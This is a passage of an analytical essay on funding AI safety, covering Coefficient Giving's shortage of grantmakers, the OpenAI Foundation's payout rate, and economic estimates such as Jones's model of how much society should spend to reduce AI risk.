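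Three conversions are weak evidence that converting makes a nonprofit grow. Nonprofits that convert tend to have something to sell, so they would probably have grown more than average even as nonprofits. Many people in AI safety also regret OpenAI's growth. Investors usually want a company to do whatever sells best, and the most valuable safety research may have no buyer. Hobbhahn advised founders to find out early whether an investor's plans were compatible with their own.

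The case for a nonprofit is strongest when the work is judging AI companies. A business that depended on fees from the companies it assessed would have a reason to judge them leniently. METR accepts free use of these companies' models, but it takes no money from them and no donations from their employees. Security tools and software for testing models are better suited to a company, since customers can see whether they work. Donors can support such companies without becoming ordinary investors, for example by offering interest-free loans or promising to buy the product if it proves useful.

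Pathways AI suggests that a very rich foundation could copy venture studios, investment firms that choose an idea, look for founders and build the company with them. Sutter Hill, one of the most successful, invested $3.1 billion in 2021. The method is harder to expand than this comparison implies, because venture studios back businesses that can earn their own income and attract other investors. Pathways AI also expects a shortage of talent at every stage, both founders and people able to run a whole area of work.

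### Larger organisations or more of them

On the assumptions of the worked example, dividing a single organisation of 200 people into ten groups of 20 would increase the number of managers needed from 34 to 40. The groups could do without directors, but they would need ten people, rather than one, able to lead an organisation and set its direction. They would also have ten payrolls, ten boards and ten sets of grant applications.

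Having several independent organisations would make the field less exposed to one leader's mistakes. When Redwood shrank, its former staff could look for work at other groups. Independent organisations can also try different approaches, though only if their founders want to. One person who replied to Kidd argued that the reason to found an organisation is that everyone else is neglecting a problem, and feared that incubators and pitching would instead produce a fifth company that evaluates models. Where an organisation already does the work well, a newcomer usually has to offer more than extra staff.

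Existing organisations can take far more money at once than new ones. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists general grants from Coefficient Giving of $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. The second looks like the first third of the $68 million Epoch is to receive over three years. Redwood has been promised at least $35 million a year. Together, the two organisations would receive about $58 million a year. Hobbhahn's starter grants cost at most $1.5 million per group, so spending the same amount on them would mean finding founders for 39 new groups every year.

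Most of the money that donors want to spend soon will have to go to existing organisations, which may hire faster than they can find managers. Increasing grants in stages, as managers settle in, would reduce that risk. New groups need little money at first but may provide much of the field's capacity five years later. Starting 20 of them at Hobbhahn's highest rate, $1.5 million each, would cost $30 million, about 3% of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. If two of them grew to METR's present size, they would together employ 70 people.

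METR refuses donations from AI company employees, so Anthropic's staff can't pay for METR's expansion, however many people METR could hire. They could still help indirectly by taking over grants to other organisations from donors without ties to AI companies, who could then give more to METR.

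## Coefficient Giving and the shortage of grantmakers

Coefficient Giving expects to supply more than half of the money donors commit to AI safety in 2026. Its staff say they could grant more if their team were larger. If that is right, a new donor's money may do little until the field has more grantmakers to direct it.

### From small grants to a billion dollars a year

Coefficient Giving began funding AI safety in 2015, under the name Open Philanthropy. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the field then lacked talent and a clear strategy, so the early money went mainly to training programmes and new research centres. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff.

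Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding more than doubled in 2025, to $351 million. Technical research alone received $157 million that year through more than 200 grants, over three times the previous year's $46 million.

Staff numbers grew more slowly. In 2023 the recruitment post *New roles on my team* described technical safety giving as far below where it should be and invited people to help expand it. Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants at Coefficient Giving, later agreed with a critic that a lack of grantmakers had held this work back for a year or two. But he added that when his team looked for missed opportunities, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding.

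In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Julian Hazell (2026) estimates that Coefficient Giving's programme staff for global catastrophic risks, including pandemics as well as AI, doubled between 2019 and 2022, then grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 by the end of 2025. Over the whole period, that is about 26% to 31% a year. In mid-2026, Manifund counted 70 people working on AI safety at Coefficient Giving, 13 at Longview Philanthropy and no more than eight at any other funder.

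Berger warned in March 2026 that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because some teams would spend their time creating organisations that could use a lot of money in 2027 and 2028. But by September, Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, nearly three times the 2025 figure.

Faster decisions were part of the reason. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after first speaking to the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the institute he founded to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety.

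Grants also got much bigger. More than half of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving has made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. The largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, Geoffrey Irving's new alignment research organisation. With the latest grants to Redwood and Epoch, the total is about $300 million, though not all of it is for this year.

Coefficient Giving planned to hire about 70 people this year across all its causes. Even if half of them joined the AI teams, those teams would have grown more slowly than their grant commitments, so each grantmaker must be committing much more money than in 2025.

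### What a grantmaker does

The most familiar part of the job is judging applications. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide that draws on interviews with grantmakers, they read the proposal, talk to people who have worked with the applicant, and ask experts whether the idea makes sense. Then they decide how much to offer and on what conditions. They seldom calculate cost-effectiveness, relying mostly on judgement and on how similar grants turned out. One call for proposals can bring in 500 projects, and the rejected ones take time too. One grantmaker tries to find whatever would lead to a "no" fastest, to leave more time for the best proposals.

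Renewals are usually quicker because the grantmaker already knows the organisation. Some grantmakers also use them to change what a grantee does. While at Coefficient Giving, Hazell suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, start a fellowship in practical policy skills. The institute had already considered the idea and went ahead because of his advice and a grant.

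In active grantmaking, the grantmaker identifies a missing project and recruits someone to found it. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, gives examples in *AI Safety Is Extremely Bottlenecked on Grantmakers*: a credible scorecard for AI companies, more specialised auditors, and technology for checking whether countries comply with an AI agreement. The grantmaker has to study the area, outline an organisation, find a founder who isn't already doing something equally useful, and help that person get started. An applicant normally does most of this before asking for money.

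A rough example shows how much the type of work matters. Suppose a grantmaker works 1,500 hours a year and spends a third of them on hiring, strategy and advice, as Hazell guesses he did. That leaves 1,000 hours for grants. The other numbers here are invented:

| Type of work | Hours per grant made | Size of grant | Placed in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewals | 50 | $5 million | $100 million |
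| Applications (five read for each one funded) | 50 | $1 million | $20 million |
| Active grantmaking | 250 | $2 million | $8 million |

The four organisations in the last row may need much more money later. If two of them grow enough to use $5 million a year, a grantmaker can renew both in 100 hours. Berger likewise says of real grants that creating a grantee takes far more labour per dollar at first, but can enable the field to use more money later. He also says many of Coefficient Giving's best grants came about this way and were far above its funding bar, so a funder that judged its staff by the money they moved each year would discourage some of their most useful work.

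But active grantmaking risks treating grantees like subcontractors who carry out the funder's plan, which Berger warns against. A founder who arrives with a proposal often knows the problem better than the grantmaker, but a recruited founder may not.

### How many grantmakers $10 billion would need

In May 2026 Muehlhauser claimed that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably grant more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient Giving hired one fewer grantmaker, that money would usually go unspent for another year.

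Hazell had estimated in March that 30 to 60 people worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. Including managers, advisers and people in related jobs raised the estimate to between 70 and 90.

The number of grantmakers a given budget requires is

grantmakers needed = yearly giving ÷ amount each grantmaker places in a year

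If each grantmaker gave away $100 million a year, it would take 100 of them to give away $10 billion a year, roughly what climate philanthropy receives. At $30 million each, it would take about 330. If the number of grantmakers grew by 30% a year, close to Coefficient Giving's past rate, it would take about two years to grow from 60 to 100 and about nine to grow from 30 to 330.

Employing 330 grantmakers would cost about $106 million a year, or 1% of the money they would give away, assuming $320,000 per person, the cost of employing a researcher at a small nonprofit. Finding them would be much harder than paying them, because 330 people is about a quarter of the field's present staff, and most funders want grantmakers who know the field well.

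Muehlhauser's range is consistent with current grantmaking. If 30 to 60 people place the $1.85 billion that donors expect to commit in 2026, they average $31 million to $62 million each. A new grantmaker might place less than that average, because they would mostly handle projects that colleagues had left aside, which may be smaller or take longer.

Muehlhauser also expected most of his team's new hires to work on strategy and active grantmaking. At the invented rate of $8 million a year per grantmaker, placing $10 billion in one year entirely through active grantmaking would take 1,250 people. Anyone who wants to spend that much soon will have to rely mainly on large grants to existing organisations, and use active grantmaking to prepare for later years.

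### Why the posts are hard to fill

Muehlhauser said that Coefficient Giving had extended its application deadline because too few people had applied. A reader later posted the organisation's rejection email, which mentioned more than 1,500 applications, and concluded that the shortage was imaginary.

An organisation can have 1,500 applicants and still lack people to hire, as METR and other research organisations have found. Hazell's explanation was that plenty of bright young people apply, but few have the experience to manage others and build a programme. Funders are also cautious about giving someone influence over millions of dollars. A manager can check a researcher's paper before it goes out, whereas checking a grantmaker's judgement of a founder means repeating much of the work. Hazell also thought Coefficient Giving had probably made mistakes by hiring too slowly.

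Hazell gave this answer in response to the blogger Scott Alexander, who complained that job advertisements should say so if funders really want people with six years' experience. Muehlhauser replied that funders often don't need that much experience. He said his team had hired four people during or soon after their studies, and all four had directed a lot of grant money within 18 months. The limit was how many beginners the team's managers could take on.

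That makes the shortage of grantmakers partly a shortage of managers, and one reader asked why Coefficient Giving didn't hire more of them. It may be trying, but experienced people have other choices. Berger says some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at an AI company, which they consider about as useful as working at Coefficient Giving.

Another reader, Peter Slattery, proposed letting many more people start by making very small grants or working part-time, then giving larger budgets to those who do well. In *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, Kim (2026) mentions a course for new grantmakers that she is preparing with the training organisation BlueDot Impact. Both ideas would cost little. Many people might make no grants at first, as with the FTX Future Fund's regrantors, but a funder would learn more from watching 100 people give away $50,000 each than from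 reading 1,500 application forms.

### Placing money with less work

Alexander also doubted that funders had to wait for new grantmakers before giving more. He named five organisations that he thought could each put another $10 million to good use: Apollo, METR, MATS, Palisade (which studies dangerous AI behaviour) and Tarbell (which supports journalism about AI). He hadn't thought the list through and offered it only to show that such organisations exist.

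Another reader pointed out that Coefficient Giving had already funded nearly all of them. Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave several reasons why a good organisation might still lack money. It might want a larger share of its income from other donors. It might be able to do some good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's bar. It might have found new uses for money since its last grant, or it might be waiting for someone to review its renewal.

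More grantmakers would fix only the delays in reviewing. They wouldn't supply the other donors that some organisations want, and projects below the bar would still not be funded. Muehlhauser didn't say how common each reason was, so his reply doesn't show how much funding is held up by a lack of staff. Alexander's list is also weaker for including METR, whose director says it can raise money but can't find people, so another $10 million might not have helped it much.

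Alexander's other example was the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which gives away money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It hires people who know the field, sometimes including Alexander, for a month or two to assess applicants. According to Manifund, SFF gave $35 million in 89 grants in 2025, an average of about $390,000. Alexander argued that if hiring temporary assessors works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and if it doesn't, SFF should stop.

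A third possibility is that quick assessments find worthwhile grants but slower ones find better grants. Muehlhauser said he sometimes knew something unfavourable about an SFF grantee and wondered whether evaluators with more time would have made the same choice. Another reader suggested that Coefficient Giving tell SFF which applicants it had doubts about and which it hadn't had time to assess. Where the information isn't confidential, this would be an easy way to improve both funders' grants.

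SFF's method may save less labour than it seems to. Based on 2025 giving and mid-2026 staff counts, SFF gave about $4.4 million per staff member and Coefficient Giving about $5.7 million, and SFF's staff count excludes its temporary evaluators. SFF's clear advantage is that it can add evaluators for a few weeks without managing them all year.

Lightcone Commons, a platform that grew partly out of work on SFF's process, lets donors follow the advice of outside evaluators and split the cost of grants. It aims to run four rounds a year with less work for applicants and evaluators. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, is among the first backers of this quicker approach.

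A reader named Buhl asked why Coefficient Giving didn't just investigate each grant less thoroughly. Hazell replied that funders already seemed to be investigating less thoroughly than a year earlier, and Coefficient Giving's changes this year support this. How far funders should reduce their investigations depends on how much worse the grants become as a result.

Suppose a funder has $100 million and five grantmakers. Each grantmaker can place $10 million a year by investigating grants carefully or $20 million a year by investigating them lightly. Carefully investigated grants do 10 units of good per million dollars, and lightly investigated ones do 8.

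| Staff and method | Placed this year | Good done |
|---|---|---|
| Five grantmakers, careful | $50 million | 500 |
| Five grantmakers, lighter | $100 million | 800 |
| Ten grantmakers, careful | $100 million | 1,000 |

Hiring five more people adds 500 units if the alternative is leaving half the money in the bank, but only 200 if the alternative is making grants after lighter investigations. Muehlhauser assumes the first alternative when he claims that money would otherwise sit in an account, so he probably overstates what a new grantmaker adds.

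If the funder's bar were 9 units per million, however, the lightly checked grants would fall short, and it should keep the $50 million until it had the staff to investigate carefully. Some projects also need more care than others. A mediocre conference wastes its budget, but a bad grant to a company that trains powerful models could do lasting harm, as critics of the early grant to OpenAI believe. Checking conferences lightly and such companies thoroughly would save much of the time at little risk.

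### Whether the field has too few grantmakers

Marcus Abramovitch questioned whether there is a shortage by comparing the number of grantmakers with the size of the field. He extended an earlier staff count to estimate that about 1,400 people work on AI safety, and assumed there are 50 grantmakers, or one for every 28 people. If the average organisation has ten people, each grantmaker looks after about three organisations. Many of the 1,400 work at companies or in government and don't need grants, and renewing a grant to an organisation like MATS shouldn't take long.

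The actual workload looks similar. Manifund found 226 Coefficient Giving grants in public records for 2025, or about three for each of the 70 people on its AI safety staff in mid-2026. This count leaves out rejected applications, and the 70 may include people who don't investigate grants. Even so, renewals and ordinary applications seem unlikely to fill all of the staff's time.

A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low and was the wrong comparison. Much of the job is bringing people into the field, the grantmaker argued, so it would be better to count everyone who could work on AI safety if they had funding. Abramovitch was unconvinced, since that number could include almost anybody. He added that if there is plenty of money and little to spend it on, perhaps some grantmakers should do the work themselves.

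Aaron Scher took this further, arguing that a funder with lots of money and many strong applicants can lower its bar and give faster. He thought Coefficient Giving had lots of money but few strong applicants, so it needed more good projects rather than more people to read applications. In that position, hiring grantmakers makes sense only if they are good at creating projects. Favaloro did not find many excellent projects waiting for money, which supports Scher's description, at least for technical research before 2025.

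In AI governance, by contrast, Hazell regularly saw proposals that might have met the bar get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to examine them. Both accounts could be accurate, since they concern different teams and partly different years. If so, more grantmakers would have helped governance more than technical research.

It is harder to judge how well active grantmaking works. Muehlhauser reports strong success, much of it with founders from outside his team's usual circles, and Hazell says that many of the best examples are confidential. The public examples show that grantmakers can get useful projects started, but Coefficient Giving hasn't published how many searches for a founder fail, or how the resulting organisations compare with those whose founders came forward on their own. Buhl concluded from experience with an incubator that starting one organisation usually achieves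 more than persuading others to start a couple, because it is hard to pass on a vision and most talented people are already busy.

The people making these claims also have a stake in the answer. Muehlhauser was recruiting, Hazell was moving to another funder, and Alexander sometimes works for SFF. 80,000 Hours, which also recommends grantmaking as a career, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Their first-hand knowledge is still valuable, but it supports the claim that grantmakers are busy better than the claim that another 100 grantmakers would do more good than another 100 founders or research managers.

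### A shortage at one funder's bar

Coefficient Giving gives far more money to global health than to AI safety, with much less need for its own grantmakers. Its commitments to GiveWell's recommendations total $4.5 billion over three years (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*), and GiveWell's researchers choose the grants. AI safety has no adviser of that size, and creating one would require many of the same scarce grantmakers. Berger doubts that moving grantmakers from a funder's payroll to a grantee's saves much work.

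Coefficient Giving has also lowered its bar in global health this year. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* reports that the funder now requires each dollar to do at least 1,000 times as much good as its benchmark, down from 2,000. The benchmark is the good done by giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Unchanged projects worth 1,500 times the benchmark therefore became fundable.

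80,000 Hours notes that Coefficient Giving doesn't use this measure for AI safety. Its bar there depends more on its grantmakers' judgment of a project. An outsider can't easily tell whether it rejected a project because it was too weak or because it would take too long to assess. In either case, another donor with a lower bar or more time might reasonably fund it.

The debate suggests that Coefficient Giving would probably make more and better grants with more staff, but gives little reason to think that the field has run out of uses for money in the meantime. Coefficient Giving's commitments nearly tripled this year, mainly because its grantmakers worked faster and gave more to each organisation, and its staff still see promising projects they have no time for. That growth could be harder to repeat, because much of it came from a few very large grants and the organisations that received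 them now have to hire.

Coefficient Giving opened *Project Tailwind* in September 2026 to find founders using less of its grantmakers' time. People who want to start an ambitious AI safety project can apply for initial funding, and promising applicants get a conversation and a rapid decision. Coefficient Giving doesn't expect to answer every submission and may stop accepting them if too many arrive. If it published how many good proposals it had no time to pursue, donors could measure the shortage of grantmakers much better than they can now.

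## The OpenAI Foundation and the case for spending faster

The OpenAI Foundation is much richer than any other AI safety donor and has far less practice at giving money away. It ended 2025 with about $167 billion in assets and made about $41 million in grants that year. Some critics think it should already be giving away tens of billions of dollars a year.

### What the foundation owns and what it has given

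OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab and set up a for-profit business in 2019. An agreement with regulators in October 2025 left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the business and set its stake at about a quarter of the shares. OpenAI valued that stake at $130 billion, according to *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion* (Beaty, 2026). By the end of 2025, the foundation held shares worth $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, according to *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (EconoTimes, 2026).

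The foundation has committed $25 billion to health research and to what it calls AI resilience, but has set no deadline for spending it. In March 2026 it also promised to give at least $1 billion over the following year. The table draws on *Resilience in the age of AI*, an essay by Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the resilience programme, and on two foundation announcements, *Update on the People-First AI Fund* and *Supporting Communities* (2026).

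| Programme | Grants | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI resilience | over $130 million, still being finalised when Zaremba wrote | Preventing pandemics, cybersecurity, model safety, effects on young people |
| Life sciences | $100 million | Treating and preventing diseases such as Alzheimer's |
| People-First AI Fund, first year | $50 million | Community groups, 208 of them in the first round |
| People-First AI Fund, 2026 | $50 million | 163 nonprofits in community services, the arts and local journalism |

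A separate programme covers jobs and the economy. The foundation seems to have moved quickly since the spring. It approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and has paid out several hundred million, according to a Chinese news brief published by TMTPost on 4 December, *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. The programmes in the table account for less than $300 million of that.

Little of the itemised money is for AI safety in the sense used here. Only one of the four resilience areas, model safety, is about keeping AI systems under control. If the four areas shared the $130 million equally, model safety would get about $33 million. Manifund's guess that the foundation will give $250 million to AI safety in 2026 may be too high, unless it includes work on pandemics and cybersecurity or much of the remaining $700 million.

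### Manheim's three futures

A charitable fund's *payout rate* is the share of its assets that it gives away in a year. US law requires most private foundations to pay out about 5%, but the rule doesn't cover the OpenAI Foundation or the donor-advised funds that many rich people use. For the OpenAI Foundation, 5% would be about $8.4 billion a year. The $1 billion it has promised amounts to a payout rate of 0.6%.

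In *$1 billion is not enough*, David Manheim (2026) considers three futures and argues that even 5% would be too cautious. He thinks the foundation should spend tens of billions a year whatever happens to OpenAI.

In the first, AI improves steadily and OpenAI keeps growing. The foundation's shares then gain value much faster than 5% a year, so the foundation would keep getting richer if it gave away only 5%. Manheim thinks it would be irresponsible not to spend a large part of the gain.

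In the second scenario, OpenAI builds AI that transforms the world. The foundation becomes very rich, but so does everyone else, and charity matters less once AI is curing diseases and ending poverty. OpenAI has said it expects roughly human-level AI within about five years, so Manheim would have the foundation plan to spend everything within ten.

In the third future, AI turns out to be a bubble or OpenAI falls behind its competitors. In that case, the foundation should sell as many shares as it can while the price is high. This future looks more likely than it did when Manheim wrote in March, when OpenAI's revenue was tripling every year. EconoTimes reports that by the end of November, OpenAI's annualised revenue had been stuck at about $50 billion for two months.

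A possible crash is a good reason to sell shares quickly but a much weaker reason to give the proceeds away quickly. The foundation could sell $25 billion of shares, buy government bonds and spend the money over ten years. That would protect the money from a crash and give the foundation the kind of reserve that could have spared NIH's grantees a sudden stop in funding. Steady growth doesn't favour spending quickly either, since fast-rising shares are worth keeping. Only the second future gives a direct reason to spend before a particular date.

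Manheim also argues that the foundation would keep control of OpenAI after a sale, because its power to appoint the company's directors comes from a special class of shares. He says that if the sale caused the share price to collapse, that would prove the company had been overvalued. But a very large sale can temporarily push down the price of even a sound company, and the foundation would then raise less for charity. He concedes that the foundation and the company have almost the same directors, which gives the people who decide on a sale a reason to avoid one.

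### Learning to give away billions

Tobias Häberli replied that giving away billions of dollars well is very hard for a new foundation. Coefficient Giving directed a little over $4 billion between 2014 and mid-2025, and first directed more than $1 billion in a single year in 2025. Häberli therefore thought $1 billion was an ambitious start, and wanted the OpenAI Foundation to publicly promise a payout rate of 5% by about 2028.

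Manheim answered that the foundation was already in its second year and could give through experienced organisations such as GiveWell, Coefficient Giving and the Gates Foundation while it trained its own staff. He also thought it was inconsistent for its directors to expect human-level AI within a few years but plan to reach 5% in 2028.

Häberli asked whether the directors expected that. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, clearly does, but the other directors' views were less clear, and Manheim accepted the point. Another director with short timelines has since joined the foundation's board. He is Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, and he joined in September. In Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, he says that AI could take over AI research entirely within several months to several years. He puts the risk of a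 catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

If the reported $1 billion of approvals is right, the foundation took eight months to reach a level of funding that Coefficient Giving took more than a decade to reach. That is decent evidence that a new funder can approve large sums across several causes. It does little to show whether Häberli was wrong, because he worried about choosing well, and nobody will know for some years how well the foundation chose.

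### Waiting for the money to grow

Michael Townsend objected that if OpenAI grows quickly, the foundation can do more by waiting. Townsend suggested that many grantees would choose $10,000 in six years over $100 now.

Manheim replied that a foundation growing that fast could give away $20 billion a year and lose only about 13% of its eventual fortune. But 13% is the loss from a single gift at the start. If $150 billion grows a hundredfold in six years, it becomes $15 trillion, and the first $20 billion given away would have become $2 trillion. Giving $20 billion at the start of each of the six years would reduce the final sum by about $3.7 trillion, or 25%.

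His better reply was that $15 trillion would be far harder to spend well than $150 billion. That difficulty outweighs the growth only if the returns to spending fall fast enough.

Suppose a donor can spend money in two periods, early and late, and that whatever the donor keeps grows by a factor g in between. Let p be the chance that late spending still matters. It may not, if a catastrophe has already happened or if AI has solved the problem. If the benefits of spending are logarithmic in both periods, the best plan is

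share to spend early = 1 ÷ (1 + p)

The growth factor has disappeared. With a hundred times as much money to spend, each late dollar does a hundredth as much good, and the two effects cancel. For other curves, growth does matter. Using η again for how fast returns fall, the formula becomes

share to spend early = 1 ÷ (1 + (p × g^(1 − η))^(1/η))

With Townsend's hundredfold growth, the results are:

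| η | Spend early if late money is sure to matter | Spend early if the chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 4% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 91% | 93% |

Townsend is right if returns fall slowly, and Manheim if they fall fast. How fast they fall matters more than beliefs about when dangerous AI will arrive. Taking Christiano's 15% as the chance that late money comes too late would raise the share to spend early in the logarithmic case only from 50% to 54%. The chance that AI goes well and makes charity less important would raise that share further.

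The model leaves out that early spending makes later money more useful, by starting groups that can grow and by building up research findings. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company dividing its computing between customers, safety research and making AI more capable during 18 months of very rapid progress. Under Gan's main assumptions, the company should take the most computing from customers for safety research, relative to what customers keep, near the start, because early findings reduce the risk for all the remaining time. In some older economic models, by contrast, society should move resources into safety as it gets richer. One reason for the difference is that the danger in Gan's model ends with the period of rapid progress, so there is no later time to save for.

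For AI safety alone, the foundation hardly has to choose between spending now and saving for later. Donors expect to commit about $1.85 billion to the whole field in 2026. Paying for all of it would use about 1% of the foundation's assets, and the rest could be left to grow. The choice becomes difficult only for causes that can use tens of billions of dollars immediately.

### Chances that expire

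Some people who work in AI policy also favor spending faster because politicians are still forming their views on AI, and a group that wants to influence them needs years to build a reputation. The first people to define a problem also tend to shape how others discuss it. A grant made in 2028 can't change the result of an earlier vote or give a think tank the experience it would have gained if funded two years sooner. A donor who waited until after the US midterm elections in November 2026 lost the chance to affect what candidates said about AI during the campaign.

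This argument is persuasive for groups that take years to become credible, because later grants can't make up for a late start. It is less persuasive as a general rule, because new opportunities keep appearing. A new Congress meets in January 2027, and a serious accident could create more interest in AI legislation than years of advocacy. A donor who had already spent everything would regret being unable to respond.

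The OpenAI Foundation is also badly placed to fund the opportunities that expire soonest. US law bars charities from supporting candidates and limits how much they can lobby. METR, which takes no money from AI companies, can't accept the foundation's either. A legislator might discount a think tank's advice on regulating OpenAI if the foundation, OpenAI's largest charitable shareholder, had paid for it. So the policy argument for giving sooner applies mainly to individual donors, especially those with no ties to AI companies.

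### Room in charity, or room in AI safety

After publishing his article, Manheim added an answer to the question of whether charities could use so much money. He gave three examples.

The first was GiveWell, whose recommended charities save a life for around $5,000. Manheim guessed that they might have room for only another $1 billion at that price, but that GiveWell could use ten times as much if it accepted $6,000 per life. The second was GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people, which he thought could use billions more. The third was Coefficient Giving, which he expected would struggle to spend another $10 billion a year but could quickly use a reasonable fraction of it.

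The claim about GiveWell implies that returns fall very slowly. If the cost of saving a life rises from $5,000 to $6,000, each dollar does a sixth less good. If spending could rise tenfold before that happened, η would be about 0.08. Under the logarithmic rule, a tenfold rise in spending would raise the cost of saving a life to $50,000. Manheim offers no evidence that returns fall so slowly, and Coefficient Giving's decision this year to halve its bar in global health suggests that they fall faster. A funder would have had less reason to lower its bar that far if several billion dollars' worth of projects lay just below the old one.

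Cash transfers are a much better example. GiveDirectly needs staff to find recipients and prevent fraud, but it doesn't need a new idea or an unusual founder for each extra million dollars. The recipients decide how to use the money. Returns fall as a programme reaches people who are less poor, but there are so many very poor people that this happens slowly.

These examples are good evidence that the OpenAI Foundation could give away much more than $1 billion a year, particularly since it already funds health, but they don't show that AI safety could use the money. Researchers can't turn a grant into a safer AI model as directly as a family can buy a roof with cash. Coefficient Giving is the only one of the three that funds AI safety, and by the earlier estimate, granting $10 billion a year in that field would take 100 to 330 grantmakers.

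Manheim thinks the OpenAI company, not the foundation, should pay for alignment research, since the company's charter requires it to develop AI safely. He thinks the foundation should use its power over the company to insist on this. Zaremba disagrees, at least in part. He accepts that AI companies spend a lot on safety, but argues that society also needs research that benefits the whole field and independent institutions to evaluate the companies' models. This division of work is convincing, although the foundation's ties to OpenAI make it an awkward sponsor for the evaluators.

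If the foundation gave away $20 billion a year and a tenth of it went to model safety, the field would receive $2 billion a year from this source alone, more than all its donors together expect to commit in 2026. A tenth is roughly the share the table implies if the four resilience areas are equal.

### Jones's estimate of what the risk would justify

Other writers start from the danger and work out how much society should be willing to pay to reduce it. The best-known estimate is from the Stanford economist Charles Jones, whose *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) begins with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of a year's GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease with a death rate of around 0.3%. Many experts think advanced AI is at least that dangerous.

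US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is about 5% of GDP a year. This is the most people should pay to remove the risk completely, and it doesn't account for measures that may remove only part of it.

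To include that, Jones imagines a typical person who lives through one period of ten years, at the end of which AI either kills everyone or doesn't. The person chooses an amount x to spend on reducing the risk, so as to maximise

u(income − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u is the satisfaction from consumption during the period, δ(x) is the chance of extinction after spending x, V is the value of the life that follows if there is no extinction, and β is a discount for its lying in the future. The best x is the one at which a further dollar of consumption is worth exactly as much as the extra safety it could buy. Jones rearranges this condition into a product of three things:

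share spent ÷ share consumed = effect of spending × size of the risk × value of life

The effect of spending is the percentage fall in risk when spending rises by 1%. Jones guesses that it is at least 0.01. He assumes a 1% risk and values a life at 180 years of average consumption ($10 million divided by $56,000). Multiplying these three numbers gives 1.8% of GDP.

The full model needs an assumption about how the risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline case, the risk starts at 1% and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP removes half of that removable part, leaving 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP would lower the risk to 0.625%. The next table shows the model's optimal annual spending as a share of GDP, first for the baseline and then with one assumption changed at a time.

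| Assumption | Best yearly spending (share of GDP) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years instead of ten | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, where the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. In an interview for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) reports that Jones concluded the best level was at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

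These results are inconsistent with the value of life they assume. With GDP at $85,000 per person, spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs each American about $134,000. In the model, this spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, a quarter of its cost.

The cause appears to be a mix-up of units. The model counts spending in ten-year periods but values a life in single years of consumption, so it overstates the benefit of spending by a factor of ten. Correcting this has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The baseline answer of 15.8% then applies to a risk of 10%, and the 8.3% in the second row applies to a risk of 5%. At the baseline risk of 1%, the best amount to spend would be zero.

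Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Anyone who accepts those estimates and his assumptions about what spending achieves can still justify spending several per cent of GDP. His claim that a 1% risk is enough does not hold in the full model. In the simpler calculation, the same correction lowers the figure from 1.8% of GDP to 0.18%. That would still be about $56 billion a year for the United States, thirty times what donors expect to commit to AI safety in 2026, though it depends on his guess about the effect of spending.

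That guess is the weakest part of the exercise, because nobody has measured how much AI risk falls for each billion dollars spent. Jones's random draws cover nearly everything from no effect to almost complete success. By contrast, economists have decades of evidence on the value people place on avoiding a risk of death, and surveys at least record what experts think about AI.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach an even larger figure using a different method. They estimate that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year, forever, to avoid a risk at the very bottom of the range of expert opinion. This estimate assumes that the payment makes a good outcome certain, which no one can offer. They also call the underinvestment in alignment research "colossal", but that would follow only if more research could remove a large part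 of the risk.

### Targets taken from other budgets

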